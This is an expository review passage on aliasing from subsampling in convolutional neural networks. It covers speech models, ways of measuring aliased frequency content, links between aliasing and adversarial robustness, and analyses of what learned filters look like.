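A similar task appeared earlier in speech recognition. Networks that learn from raw sound waves have to shrink very long inputs, so they pool heavily along the time axis between convolutions. Gong and Poellabauer (2018), in *Impact of Aliasing on Deep CNN-Based End-to-End Acoustic Models*, tested whether the resulting aliasing affects such models. In one of their experiments, a CNN did not effectively distinguish the frequencies of one-dimensional signals.

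Ribeiro and Schön suggest that the earlier network failed because its intermediate layers had few filters, and add that its architecture, which stacks temporal and two-dimensional convolutions, may also have contributed. The first explanation is plausible because preserving every possible one-dimensional signal takes at least as many channels as the total stride. Heavy pooling soon pushes that number into the hundreds, whereas the oscillation ResNet's two strides require only 16 channels. But Ribeiro and Schön did not rerun the earlier network with more filters, and the two experiments also differ in signal dimension and architecture, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered.

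Coppieters de Gibson and Garner (2022) did vary the number of filters and the subsampling separately in a later speech experiment, reported in *Low-Level Physiological Implications of End-to-End Learning of Speech Recognition*. They used SincNet, a network whose first layer consists of band-pass filters with learned cutoff frequencies. In the standard design, max pooling directly after that layer shortens the signal by a factor of three. They measured the phone error rate, roughly the share of speech sounds the network gets wrong.

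| First-layer filters | Subsampling after the first layer | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | threefold, max pooling | 17.5% |
| 128 | threefold, max pooling | 17.1% |
| 30 | threefold, average pooling | 17.1% |
| 30 | none, moved to the last convolutional layer | 16.8% |

Postponing the first subsampling step helped more than quadrupling the number of filters, even though the total reduction stayed the same. If extra filters compensate for aliasing in this network, they do so only partly. The differences are small, though, and Coppieters de Gibson and Garner do not report the spread over repeated runs. Postponing the subsampling also makes the middle layers process more data, which could help for reasons unrelated to aliasing.

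Nobody appears to have repeated the oscillation task itself. The closest recent experiment is from July 2026. In *Structural Bottlenecks on Frequency Representation in End-to-End Audio Models*, Cosme-Clifford (2026) passed synthetic mixtures of up to 20 tones through the pretrained encoders of EnCodec and DAC, which compress sound, and Stable Audio, which generates it. An encoder is the part of a network that turns a waveform into a shorter sequence with many channels. EnCodec's strides multiply to 320, so 48,000 samples per second become 150 positions per second. Tones at 200 and 350 Hz then both appear at 50 Hz.

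Across 643 mixtures, the encoders' outputs contained 31% to 35% fewer distinct frequencies than the inputs had tones. A formula using only the strides and the input frequencies predicted a reduction of 28% to 31%, and its predictions for individual mixtures correlated with the measurements at about 0.99. Harmonic tones, whose frequencies are multiples of a common base, collided often, while strongly inharmonic ones hardly collided. Between 96% and 98% of the predicted folded frequencies appeared in the outputs, which suggests that the trained filters did not remove high tones before subsampling.

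Cosme-Clifford concludes that tones landing on the same frequency are indistinguishable and that the loss is irreversible, but the measurements don't establish this. They locate peaks in each channel's spectrum, and two tones can produce a peak at the same frequency in every channel while their relative strengths differ between channels. The two-channel derivation shows that the tones can be told apart in this case. DAC's encoder has 1,024 channels and a total stride of 512, which is twice the minimum number of channels needed to preserve any waveform. Cosme-Clifford's later tests on swapping one tone for another don't settle the question either, because they deliberately left out chords in which other tones landed on the same frequency as the swapped ones.

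Those swapping tests do show that results from single tones may not carry over to mixtures. For each of two tones played alone, Cosme-Clifford picked the five DAC channels that responded most strongly. If these channels tracked their tones reliably, replacing the first tone with the second in a chord should weaken the first set of channels and strengthen the second. This happened in only 60 of 200 chords, because the channels' responses depended on the other tones present. After a fixed bank of narrow filters split each channel into frequency bands, the energy moved in the expected direction in all 200. The information was present but spread over many channels, so a network that labels single oscillations well may not be able to identify them in a mixture.

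### Isolating redundancy

An experiment to isolate redundancy would have to change only the number of channels at the subsampling step. The first layer could be a linear convolution with m filters and a stride of 2, so that the network cannot compute the frequency before subsampling. A 1 × 1 convolution would then expand the m channels to a fixed number, and a large network, identical for every m, would process the result, so the total number of parameters would hardly change with m. A control network would use the same m filters without the stride.

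The images would need random amplitudes and sometimes several oscillations from the same merging group, and the network would have to report which oscillations are present. For low noise, theory predicts that accuracy with one oscillation of unknown amplitude should be limited at m = 1 and high at m = 2, while accuracy with up to four merging oscillations at once should keep rising until m = 4. It also predicts that the control should do well even with one channel, because a single filter without a stride can preserve the whole image. If the two networks instead improved together as m grew, the benefit of width would come from something other than undoing aliasing.

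The experiment could then hold m fixed and vary how different the filters are. *Aliasing in Convnets* provides a measure that could be used to control this. Each of its aliasing terms is a sum over all channels of the filter's response at one frequency times the complex conjugate of its response at a frequency that merges with it. The sum can be zero even if every channel aliases heavily, as it is for the Haar pair. When all the aliasing terms are zero and the channels' combined response is equally strong at every frequency, the layer preserves the energy of every input up to a constant factor, and the input can be recovered stably. The paper turns these conditions into two training penalties that take about as much computation as a forward pass through the layer. Training otherwise identical networks with and without such a penalty would show whether accuracy follows separability at a fixed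 width.

The evidence that varied filters protect a network from aliasing is indirect. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) tested PFNet18, a relative of ResNet-18 that draws its 3 × 3 filters from a small fixed set instead of learning them. Blurring the input of its three strided skip connections raised accuracy on the flower photograph dataset Flowers102 from 72.4% to 80.7%, but made no significant difference to an ordinary ResNet-18. In an illustration with two white lines on black, the fixed filters at stride 2 sometimes failed to detect one of the lines, while random 3 × 3 filters often detected both. These results fit the idea, but PFNet18 and ResNet-18 differ in more than the variety of their filters.

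Random filters also make it harder to interpret any experiment that only widens a network. In a one-dimensional layer with one input channel, stride 2 and filters of three independent random weights, each filter reads two pixels from one polyphase component and one from the other. Averaged over many such filters, the two components reach the output with energies in the ratio 2 to 1. In the terms of *Aliasing in Convnets*, the expected aliasing term is one third of the combined response, and the scatter around these values shrinks with more channels. A wide layer of this kind can separate merged frequencies stably before any training. Better accuracy in wider networks may show that redundancy is available, but it can't show that training created it.

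## Measurements of aliasing inside trained networks

The oscillation task tests what a network can still distinguish after subsampling, but it is a poor guide to how much aliasing occurs when a network processes photographs, whose feature maps contain many frequencies at once. Researchers measure that by running images through a trained network, recording the feature maps around each subsampling step and examining their spectra. The aliased share is about a half or about a tenth, depending on the measure. Researchers disagree about whether the amount of aliasing affects a network's predictions.

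### Sorting frequencies into four categories

In 2021, Ribeiro and Schön examined every channel at every point where a network subsamples. They computed the discrete Fourier transform (DFT) of the map just before subsampling, X, and of the map just after it, X′. The DFT breaks a map of m × n values into m × n frequency components. For stride 2, they divided X into a two-by-two grid of blocks, each the size of X′. By the folding formula, each component of X′ is the mean of the four components at the same position in those blocks.

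They set a threshold at one tenth of the largest component of X′ and checked which blocks exceed it at each position. This puts every component of X′ into one of four categories.

| Category | Blocks above the threshold | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No pass | None | The component is weak, and removing it would hardly change the map |
| Non-aliased | Only the block with the frequency that belongs there | The low frequency survives with little distortion |
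| Aliased | One block, but a different one | A high frequency has moved to a low one without mixing |
| Aliased-tangled | Two or more | Several frequencies have merged |

Later layers could recover the original more easily from an aliased component than from a tangled one. They only have to move an aliased component back to its own frequency, whereas separating the parts of a tangled one requires information from other channels.

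The threshold is low. The printed formula compares each block's full value with the threshold, although only a quarter of that value reaches X′. A high frequency can therefore count as significant when its contribution to the subsampled map is a fortieth as strong as the map's strongest component.

### Which block holds the low frequencies

The printed definition of "non-aliased" is flawed because it requires the first block to be the only significant one, but some low frequencies lie in other blocks, and the first block also contains high frequencies.

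A row of eight values shows the problem. Its DFT has components at the frequencies 0, π/4, π/2, 3π/4, π, −3π/4, −π/2 and −π/4, in that order. Negative frequencies appear because the DFT splits a real wave such as cos(πn/4) into two equal halves, one at π/4 and one at −π/4. The first block contains the four components from 0 to 3π/4, and the second contains the other four. After subsampling by two, four components remain, and the last is the average of the component at 3π/4, from the first block, and the one at −π/4, from the second. Of these, −π/4 is the genuine low frequency and 3π/4 is the alias.

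Taken literally, the rule would give the slow wave cos(πn/4) and the fast wave cos(3πn/4) one non-aliased and one aliased component each, although the fast wave aliases completely. In an image, the first block is the right one for only about a quarter of the components.

Ribeiro and Schön's software almost certainly assigned negative frequencies correctly, although the README of their code repository does not describe how the scripts handle them. In any real-valued map, components at opposite frequencies have equal strength, so if only the first block contributes at one position, only some other block contributes at the mirrored position. Under the literal rule, every non-aliased component except the one at zero frequency would therefore have an aliased partner, and the non-aliased share could not noticeably exceed the aliased share. For one ImageNet photograph, Ribeiro and Schön report shares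 of 65%, 33%, 1% and 1% after the first convolution of ResNet-34. If these follow the order in which the paper lists its categories, 33% of the components are non-aliased and 1% are aliased, which the literal rule cannot produce.

Even if it did not, the mistake could only have moved components between "non-aliased" and "aliased", because the other two categories depend on how many blocks exceed the threshold, not which ones.

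### ResNet-34 on photographs

Ribeiro and Schön applied the method to a ResNet-34 that classifies 73.3% of ImageNet test images correctly. The network subsamples at eight points: the first convolution, max pooling, and a strided convolution and a strided skip connection at each of the three later reductions. They write that there are seven points, but they list all eight.

Roughly half of the components were aliased or tangled, averaged over all channels and test images with each point weighted equally, and more were tangled than aliased. Weak components were more common in the early layers, and aliasing was more common in the final layers. In the example photograph, only 2% of the components were aliased after the first convolution. After the strided convolution two downsampling steps later, 35% were aliased and 39% were tangled.

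Weighting the eight points equally has a large effect on the average, because the first convolution produces 59% of all the components but counts for only an eighth of the average. If 2% is typical of that layer, an average over all components could not exceed 42%, even if everything aliased at the other seven points.

The average also includes four points where the layer cannot learn to blur, namely max pooling and the three skip connections with 1 × 1 filters. The other four points are a better test of whether training produces low-pass filters. The later example comes from one of these, a 3 × 3 convolution, and three quarters of its components still alias.

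Part of the increase with depth may occur because many deep channels respond to one kind of object part, which may occupy only one or two positions on a small map. A channel that is active at a single position and zero elsewhere has the same strength at every frequency, so all of its components count as tangled.

These measurements describe a trained network only. Without the same measurement before training, we can't tell whether training increased aliasing or reduced it.

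Ribeiro and Schön used the same method on the 20-layer ResNet that solved the oscillation task, and found that more than half of the components aliased across four subsampling points. The exact share means little because the DFT treats a map as if its opposite edges met, so a wave that does not complete a whole number of cycles spreads over many components. On a 32 × 32 grid, only 16 of the 400 classes avoid this. For a wave halfway between two DFT frequencies, a component five places from the peak has about a tenth of the peak's strength. The added noise and the ReLUs spread the signal further.

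### Right and wrong predictions

Ribeiro and Schön found almost identical distributions of the four categories for ImageNet images that ResNet-34 classified correctly and those it misclassified. They concluded that aliasing during inference has little to do with whether the network classifies an image correctly.

The comparison is evidence against the simple view that more aliasing means more errors. However, it can't show how the network would perform without aliasing, because every image passes through the same aliasing layers. If aliasing made all images slightly harder to classify, the two groups could still look the same. The categories also don't reflect which components matter for the class. Two images can have equal shares of tangled components even if the tangling affects only the background in one and covers the object in the other.

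Broad comparisons can miss damage for a similar reason. In one experiment in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026), subsampling a feature map without a filter raised the equivariance error, a measure of how far the map fails to transform along with its input, from 0.134 to 0.217. Filtering the map first reduced the error to 0.153, removing about 78% of the increase. Yet centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular index of how similar two sets of features are, showed almost no loss from subsampling. CKA compares the similarities between pairs of images, which can stay almost the same while every individual feature changes a little.

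### Shares of energy

Other researchers measure how much of a map's energy lies at frequencies that would alias, which gives strong components more weight than weak ones. In 2024, Chen and colleagues did this for a ResNet-50 that performs semantic segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel) on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The aliasing score, the share of power above the raised Nyquist limit of about 0.71π, was 5.4%, 11.5% and 11.3% at the network's last three reductions, or 9.4% on average.

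A year later, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025) used a similar measure, the aliasing ratio, in *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation*, with the ordinary limit of π/2 instead. They describe it as a share of power, but their formula sums the magnitudes of the components without squaring them, which gives weak components more influence.

These figures are consistent with Ribeiro and Schön's finding that about half of the components alias, because the measures can differ widely on the same data. Suppose a map has strength 1 in every component below π/2 in both directions and strength 0.2 in every other component. After subsampling by two, each output component combines one strong low frequency with three weak high ones. No output component can exceed (1 + 3 × 0.2)/4 = 0.4, so the threshold is at most 0.04. All three high frequencies exceed it, so every component counts as tangled.

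| Measure | Quantity | Result for this map |
|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and Schön | Share of components that are aliased or tangled | 100% |
| Aliasing ratio, formula as printed | Share of summed magnitude above π/2 | 37.5% |
| Aliasing ratio, using power | Share of power above π/2 | 10.7% |
| Aliasing score | Share of power above 0.71π | 7.1% |

The three measures are also taken at different points in the network. Ribeiro and Schön examined each map after the layer's filter and immediately before subsampling. The score and the ratio describe the map that enters the downsampling layer, so they measure fine detail that the strided filter may then weaken or strengthen. Therefore, only the four-category measurement is direct evidence of whether learned filters prevent aliasing. All three treat each channel separately, so they cannot show whether several aliased channels together still hold the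 original information.

### Fine detail and segmentation errors

Segmentation depends on the exact position of edges, so aliasing might do more harm there than in classification. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that errors at object boundaries became more common as the aliasing score rose. Of the three kinds of error they distinguished, slightly displaced boundaries occurred mainly where the score was high, while false and missed boundaries were more common where it was relatively low.

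The 2025 study found a related pattern for whole images. As the aliasing ratio rose, mean segmentation accuracy on Cityscapes gradually fell in two CNNs, ResNet and ConvNeXt, and in Swin Transformer, which uses a different mechanism, attention, but also shrinks its maps in steps. Chen and colleagues call this "aliasing degradation".

A crowded street produces more fine detail in the feature maps than an empty road, and it is also harder to segment because it contains more boundaries and smaller objects. Accuracy would therefore probably fall as the ratio rose even in a network without aliasing. To tell whether aliasing itself lowers accuracy, researchers would have to compare images of equal difficulty or change the aliasing while keeping the images the same.

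Adding noise to the images can lower the average aliasing score even as accuracy falls. In the 2024 experiments, moderate noise reduced the overlap between predicted and true regions from 78.1% to 54.1%. The score rose from 5.4% to 6.4% at the first of the three reductions, but it fell from 11.5% to 10.3% at the second and from 11.3% to 9.9% at the third, which lowered the average. Chen and colleagues attribute the later declines to early aliasing, which they say had already degraded the features and left little useful detail in the later maps. That may be right, but it means a low score can occur both when a network is working well and when its features are badly degraded.

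The 2025 paper also presents a method, spatial frequency modulation, intended to reduce aliasing without discarding detail. It resamples a feature map before each downsampling step so that areas with fine detail take up more of the grid and smooth areas take up less. Stretching a pattern to twice its width halves its frequency, so a pattern at 0.8π drops to 0.4π and can be subsampled by two without aliasing. Near the end of the network, a second module reverses the distortion by interpolation.

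On Cityscapes, the method raised the overlap of a ResNet-50 segmentation model from 78.1% to 79.5%, slightly more than fixed or adaptive blurring did. With another segmentation model, PSPNet, the gain was 3.3 percentage points when the network reduced its maps 32-fold and 1.1 points when it reduced them only eightfold. We would expect a smaller gain with fewer reductions if aliasing were responsible, but the eightfold network also started from a higher accuracy and so had less room to improve.

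These gains don't isolate the effect of aliasing. The added modules have their own trainable parameters, and one term of the training loss uses the true object boundaries to direct the denser sampling towards them. Both changes could improve segmentation even if aliasing did no harm. On the small-image dataset CIFAR-100, where the network only has to name the object, the resampling module raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 81.4% to 82.2%.

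### Does aliasing explain adversarial images?

An adversarial image is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network give the wrong answer. An attacker could plausibly use aliasing to do this. For example, the attacker could slightly brighten every even column of pixels and darken every odd column by the same amount. The average brightness wouldn't change, and a person might not see a difference, but if a layer then kept only the even columns, the whole map would become brighter.

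Ribeiro and Schön tested whether adversarial attacks increase aliasing in ResNet-34. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels in many small steps, each chosen to increase the network's error. It keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. After 100 steps, the share of aliased components had risen only slightly, so they concluded that aliasing did not seem to be the main weakness the attacks exploited.

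Their measurement could miss such an exploit, because an attack can change the strength or phase of components that already alias without creating many new ones. When about half of the components alias in ordinary images, the attack may hardly change the count.

In *Aliasing and adversarial robust generalization of CNNs*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2022) used a different measure and reached a different conclusion. They computed the output of each strided convolution twice, once normally and once with all frequencies above π/2 removed before subsampling. They summed the differences between the two spectra and averaged the sums over the feature maps. The measure is zero if nothing aliases, and it includes the effect of the layer's own filter.

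They compared ordinary networks with networks trained on adversarial images, using two ResNet variants and CIFAR-10's small photographs. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, the ordinary networks misclassified every image. The adversarially trained networks were more robust and aliased significantly less. In the smaller network, most of the reduction occurred in the earlier layers, and its last stage aliased about as much as it did with ordinary training.

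This comparison shows that a network's design alone does not determine how much it aliases, which Ribeiro and Schön's measurements could not show. Networks of the same design aliased less after a different kind of training, so ordinary training leaves aliasing that the same layers could reduce.

Grabinski and colleagues also tracked the measure during training with FGSM, a fast attack that changes the pixels in a single step. Networks trained this way can suddenly lose their resistance to stronger attacks, which they call robust overfitting. This happened around epoch 70 in the larger network and at epoch 180 in the smaller one. In both, aliasing rose sharply at the same moment and stayed high. They used this rise to decide when to stop training, ending it once the measure exceeded its recent median by 33%. Across five runs, thresholds between 30% and 35% gave the same stopping point as testing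 the network with PGD, in about two thirds of the computing time.

A reliable correlation between aliasing and loss of robustness is enough for a stopping rule, but it does not show that aliasing caused the loss. When a network becomes more sensitive to fine patterns, its filters pass more high-frequency content, which increases aliasing, and attackers also gain more patterns to exploit. Aliasing could then rise in the same epoch that robustness falls without one causing the other.

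The measure also depends on scale. The formula does not divide by the overall strength of the map, so doubling every value doubles the result. In these networks, a normalisation step follows each strided convolution on the main path, so the filter's weights can grow without changing the predictions. Part of a jump in the measure could therefore come from larger values rather than a larger aliased share.

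A stronger test is to change the network and see whether its robustness changes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, did this without showing the network any adversarial images. They blurred the feature maps before subsampling and around max pooling, and computed ReLU on a finer grid and blurred the result. They also shifted each channel upwards before ReLU so that at least 60% of its values passed through, because a ReLU that removes most of a signal can create strong new frequencies.

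ResNet-50 had the following accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack, with attack limits in brightness steps out of 255.

| Network | No attack | Limit 2 | Limit 4 | Limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 11.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Blur on the input image only | 90.8 | 29.7 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Anti-aliasing in all five blocks | 87.4 | 61.7 | 25.7 | 5.7 |
| Adversarial training | 83.6 | 74.7 | 63.9 | 42.1 |
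| Adversarial training with anti-aliasing in two blocks | 83.0 | 74.2 | 62.6 | 39.5 |

Anti-aliasing greatly improved accuracy under the weakest attack, and blurring only the input helped much less. Under the strongest attack, however, the network with anti-aliasing alone had 5.7% accuracy, compared with 42.1% for adversarial training. Anti-aliasing also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, ResNet-50's accuracy on these images fell from 66.6% to 48.5%.

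The combination with adversarial training helped most against a kind of attack that the training had not used, in which the limit applied to the total change in the image rather than to each pixel. At the strongest setting of this attack, the combined network kept 38.3% accuracy, compared with 22.3% for adversarial training alone. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba also found that treating the first two or three of the five blocks gave most of the benefit in all but one of their cases. Grabinski and colleagues found the largest differences in these earlier parts of the network, but Ribeiro and Schön counted the least aliasing there. The share of aliased components in a layer is therefore a poor guide to how much that layer contributes to a network's vulnerability.

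These experiments give better evidence of cause than the correlations do, and they support a contribution from aliasing, particularly to weak attacks. They don't show that aliasing is the main reason for adversarial images. The modifications also do more than prevent aliasing. Blurring weakens the fine patterns that many attacks use, even in a network that never subsamples. Shifting the channels upwards makes ReLU closer to linear, which may by itself change how a network responds to small disturbances. Applying the same blurs to a network that keeps its maps at full size would help to separate these effects. If the blurs improved robustness just as much there, the gain could not come from preventing aliasing at the strides.

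## What the learned filters look like

The measurements so far describe feature maps, which depend on the image and the non-linearities as well as the filters. The trained weights show what the filters alone contribute. A filter's capacity to prevent aliasing depends first on its width and position in the network.

### How well a kernel can smooth

A 1 × 1 kernel cannot smooth, and the wider a kernel is, the better it can smooth. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that an ideal low-pass filter needs a kernel as large as the feature map. Any smaller kernel has a gradual transition between the frequencies it keeps and those it removes.

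The table gives the percentage of a wave's amplitude that each of five one-dimensional filters lets through. With stride 2, 0.75π folds onto 0.25π and 0.6π folds onto 0.4π, so a good filter has high values in the first two columns and low values in the rest.

| Weights | 0.25π | 0.4π | 0.6π | 0.75π | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| (1, 1, 1)/3 | 80 | 54 | 13 | −14 | −33 |
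| (1, 2, 1)/4 | 85 | 65 | 35 | 15 | 0 |
| (1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6, 1)/64 | 62 | 28 | 4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| (−1, 0, 9, 16, 9, 0, −1)/32 | 94 | 72 | 28 | 6 | 0 |

A negative value means that the filter inverts the wave. Three equal weights still pass a third of the fastest wave, which changes sign at every sample. The first seven-weight filter nearly eliminates the aliases but also removes most of the wave at 0.4π. The second keeps more of the slow waves and less of the fast ones than (1, 2, 1)/4 does.

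Small kernels applied in sequence act as one larger filter if no non-linearity comes between them. Applying (1, 2, 1)/4 three times gives exactly the fourth filter in the table. In one dimension, three filters of three weights each can reproduce any filter of seven weights, because any degree-six polynomial with real coefficients factors into three real quadratics.

### Where the smoothing has to happen

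A ReLU between a smoothing filter and the next subsampling step can add new high frequencies. For a single wave centred on zero, these are even multiples of the wave's frequency, and the first three have 42%, 8.5% and 3.6% of the amplitude of the original frequency in the output. A pixel grid cannot represent frequencies above π, so any new frequencies above that limit alias immediately. For an input at 0.3π, the component at four times the frequency, 1.2π, appears at 0.8π. ReLU can therefore cause aliasing even in a layer that doesn't subsample.

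The activation functions GELU and Swish replace ReLU's sharp corner with a smooth bend. Vasconcelos and colleagues passed the same waves through all three functions and found that the new frequencies faded much faster with GELU and Swish. For a wave of amplitude 1, the three extra waves from GELU work out at 34%, 1.3% and 0.05% of the original. The benefit depends on the strength of the signal, because GELU is nearly linear for weak inputs and behaves like ReLU for strong ones. ReLU produces the same proportions at any amplitude.

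Vasconcelos and colleagues define the *aliasing-critical path* of a subsampling step as the operations between it and the nearest preceding non-linearity or skip connection. If there is neither, the path starts at the input image. Skip connections count because they can bring back fine detail removed by the filters they bypass. Earlier layers may still smooth so strongly that little high-frequency content remains, but the filters on the critical path are the last that can remove it before subsampling.

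The critical paths in three well-known networks differ greatly in their capacity to smooth.

| Subsampling step | Weights on the critical path | Capacity to smooth |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, first convolution | 7 × 7 | Good |
| ResNet-50, max pooling | None | None |
| ResNet-50, main path of a strided block | 3 × 3 | Rough |
| ResNet-50, strided skip connection | 1 × 1 | None |
| EfficientNet, first convolution | 3 × 3 | Rough |
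| EfficientNet, strided block | 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 | Rough to fair |
| ConvNeXt, first layer (stride 4) | 4 × 4 | Poor |
| ConvNeXt, between stages | 2 × 2 | Poor |

The table describes the version of ResNet-50 in common use. The original design put the stride in a 1 × 1 convolution on both branches, so neither branch could smooth. EfficientNet has no skip connections around its strided blocks and uses Swish, which may be why added blurs helped it less than ResNet-50.

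The more recent ConvNeXt has 7 × 7 filters in every block, but none of them is on a critical path. The last of these filters in a stage is followed by a GELU and a skip connection, and then only by a normalisation step and a 2 × 2 convolution with stride 2. A 2 × 2 kernel can at best average two neighbours in each direction, which passes 81% of a wave at 0.4π and 59% of its alias at 0.6π.

### Oriented filters

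Many filters in a network's first layer look like small patches of stripes. Their weights oscillate in one direction, stay roughly constant in the perpendicular direction and fade towards the filter's border. Such a filter responds to edges or texture with a particular orientation and spacing. Engineers call it an oriented band-pass filter because it passes a band of frequencies around a centre frequency.

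The usual explanation for oriented band-pass filters is that photographs consist largely of local edges. In *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, Hadji and Wildes (2020) propose an explanation based on convolution itself. Convolution never changes a wave's frequency, so waves (its eigenfunctions) are the natural components for describing what it does. A wave fills the whole image, but a kernel covers only a few pixels. Multiplying the wave by a window that fades with distance makes it local and produces an oriented band-pass filter. Hadji and Wildes therefore expect such filters in every layer, whatever the training images. They cite work from 1986 in which a network developed oriented filters from random noise.

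Hadji and Wildes's argument shows that band-pass filters are a convenient set of building blocks, but not that training must produce them. To test whether it does, they fitted a striped pattern under a bell-shaped window to every convolutional filter in AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG16. Most fitting errors were below 0.1, and the bulk were below 0.01. In AlexNet, the median error was under 0.04 in the first layer and under 0.02 in every later one. For comparison, adding about 6% noise to a perfect band-pass filter gave an error of 0.04.

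These errors are in the same units as the weights, and deep layers often have weights of around 0.01. Unless Hadji and Wildes first brought the filters to a common scale, an all-zero model would also have produced small errors there. The fits are also weak evidence about smoothing, because a stripe pattern with a centre frequency of zero is a blur, and Hadji and Wildes do not report the distribution of centre frequencies. Some of the poorly fitting filters had nearly constant weights, which they attribute to failed learning. These may be the most interesting filters for aliasing, since a filter with constant weights is an averaging filter.

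A band-pass filter centred above π/2 passes mainly content that will fold, but one centred below π/2 can also let aliases through. Suppose a filter is centred at 0.3π and its window has a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, which roughly fills a 7 × 7 kernel. Its response falls away from 0.3π with a standard deviation of about 0.21π, so it passes a wave at 0.6π at 37% of the filter's peak response.

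ImageNet's photographs limit aliasing in the first layer. Arizumi (2022), in *Studying inductive biases in image classification task*, points out that JPEG compression has already removed high frequencies from them. This may partly explain why Ribeiro and Schön found so few aliased components after the first convolution of ResNet-34.

### Surveys of large kernels

Depthwise filters are easier to interpret than ordinary ones. An ordinary convolution has a separate kernel for every pair of input and output channels, while a depthwise convolution applies one kernel to each channel and a 1 × 1 convolution then mixes the channels. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) saw no clear structure in random samples of kernels from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, but found repeating patterns in the depthwise kernels of newer networks, even in the deepest layers.

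They collected over a million trained 5 × 5 kernels and over a million trained 7 × 7 kernels. For each size, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce every kernel to a single number. They labelled the recurring shapes by eye. Most kernels resembled a difference of Gaussians (a narrow blob minus a broader one), the derivative of such a shape, or a cross. The method classified 97% of the kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny but only 57% of those in ConvMixer, another recent design.

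A year later, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025) reduced the collection to eight shapes in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*. Starting from 50 candidates, they repeatedly dropped the one whose removal hurt ConvNeXt V2 Tiny least, then refined the search around the survivors. They replaced every trained kernel with the closest version of one of the eight, using a separate scale and added constant for each kernel. Without retraining, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.8% for ConvNeXt V2 Huge, which has 49,632 depthwise kernels, and from 83.0% to 76.7% for the Tiny version. With eight random shapes, accuracy dropped to about 0.1%.

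Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) then described each shape mathematically in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*. One is a Gaussian blob, which smooths, and another sharpens. The other six approximate first derivatives, which measure how quickly brightness changes in some direction. Two of these are centred on a pixel and include moderate smoothing, while four are off-centre by about half a pixel and include very little.

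The four off-centre filters are close to a difference between neighbouring pixels, whose response is proportional to sin(ω/2) and increases with frequency up to π. Such a filter passes a wave at 0.75π about 2.4 times as strongly as one at 0.25π. Only one of the eight shapes is a low-pass filter, and at least four favour high frequencies. A 7 × 7 kernel is large enough to smooth its input, but most of these learned kernels do something else.

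How strongly a kernel smooths cannot be fully determined from the survey, because Babaiee and colleagues subtracted each kernel's mean before comparing shapes and restored it as the added constant. This constant acts as a seven-pixel average, which mainly affects frequencies below about 0.3π. A kernel shaped like a derivative might therefore also blur broadly, but its high-frequency response would still come mostly from its shape.

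The same shapes appear at all depths. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues) builds on this to claim that deep depthwise filters remain general instead of specialising in particular classes. For aliasing, the position of the kernels matters more than their generality. ConvNeXt's wide filters are outside the critical paths, and Babaiee and colleagues left the network's first strided layer out of their 2024 analysis. Their surveys show what training does with wide kernels, but not whether the much smaller kernels at the strides suppress aliases.

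### Smoothing that serves another purpose

In *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) found that training makes many filters in ordinary convolutions smoother. They were studying why slightly warping an image changes a network's output only a little. One way to achieve this is spatial pooling, which adds up neighbouring values so that their exact positions no longer matter. A filter with nine equal weights does this.

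To look for such filters, Tomasini and colleagues decomposed the 3 × 3 kernels of VGG11 into nine patterns, the eigenvectors of the discrete Laplace operator on a 3 × 3 grid. Each is the product of a vertical and a horizontal pattern, both proportional to one of (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1), listed here in order of increasing frequency. For each layer, they averaged the squared coefficient of each pattern over all kernels, before and after training.

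On CIFAR-10, the low-frequency patterns came to dominate in layers 2 to 6, but not in layers 1, 7 and 8. On ImageNet, they dominated in every layer except the first.

These patterns are only roughly low-pass. Even the smoothest, with equal weights, passes a third of the amplitude of a signal that flips sign at every pixel along a row. The next smoothest pattern in its direction, (1, 0, −1), has a response proportional to sin ω, so it passes 0.25π and its alias 0.75π equally well. A layer can therefore shift most of its weight to the low-frequency patterns without suppressing the frequencies that will alias.

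The layers that became smoother also don't match where VGG11 subsamples. The standard network pools after layers 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. On CIFAR-10, layers 3 and 5 became smooth even though no pooling directly follows them, and layers 1 and 8 did not become smooth even though they are followed by pooling. In every case, a ReLU and a maximum come between the filter and the subsampling, so none of the smooth filters is on a critical path.

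Tomasini and colleagues also tested whether smooth filters were enough to explain the network's growing tolerance of warped images. They measured how much a slight warp of the image changed each layer's output, and divided this by the change caused by random noise of the same size. This relative sensitivity fell from layer to layer.

A network could achieve this by pooling neighbouring positions within a channel, or by combining channels whose filters are transformed versions of one another, such as rotated copies. To distinguish these, they randomly rewired the connections between the channels of successive layers without changing any kernel. This destroys any coordination between channels but leaves each kernel's smoothness intact. If only spatial pooling mattered, the curve of relative sensitivity against depth would stay the same, and if only the combination of channels mattered, it would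 become flat.

The result was in between, so the networks used both. On CIFAR-10, the original and rewired networks diverged mainly at layers 1, 7 and 8, whose filters had not become smooth. Two quite different tests agree, which is good evidence that the smoothing in the middle layers contributes to tolerance of warping.

An artificial task provides more direct evidence that filters can learn to smooth even when there is no aliasing to suppress. Each image contained two bright pixels, and the network had to decide whether the distance between them was above or below a threshold. Tomasini and colleagues trained simple CNNs on this task without strides, so there was no subsampling to cause aliasing, yet the average filters in the early layers became nearly uniform. This averaging removed the exact position of each pixel, which was irrelevant to the answer.

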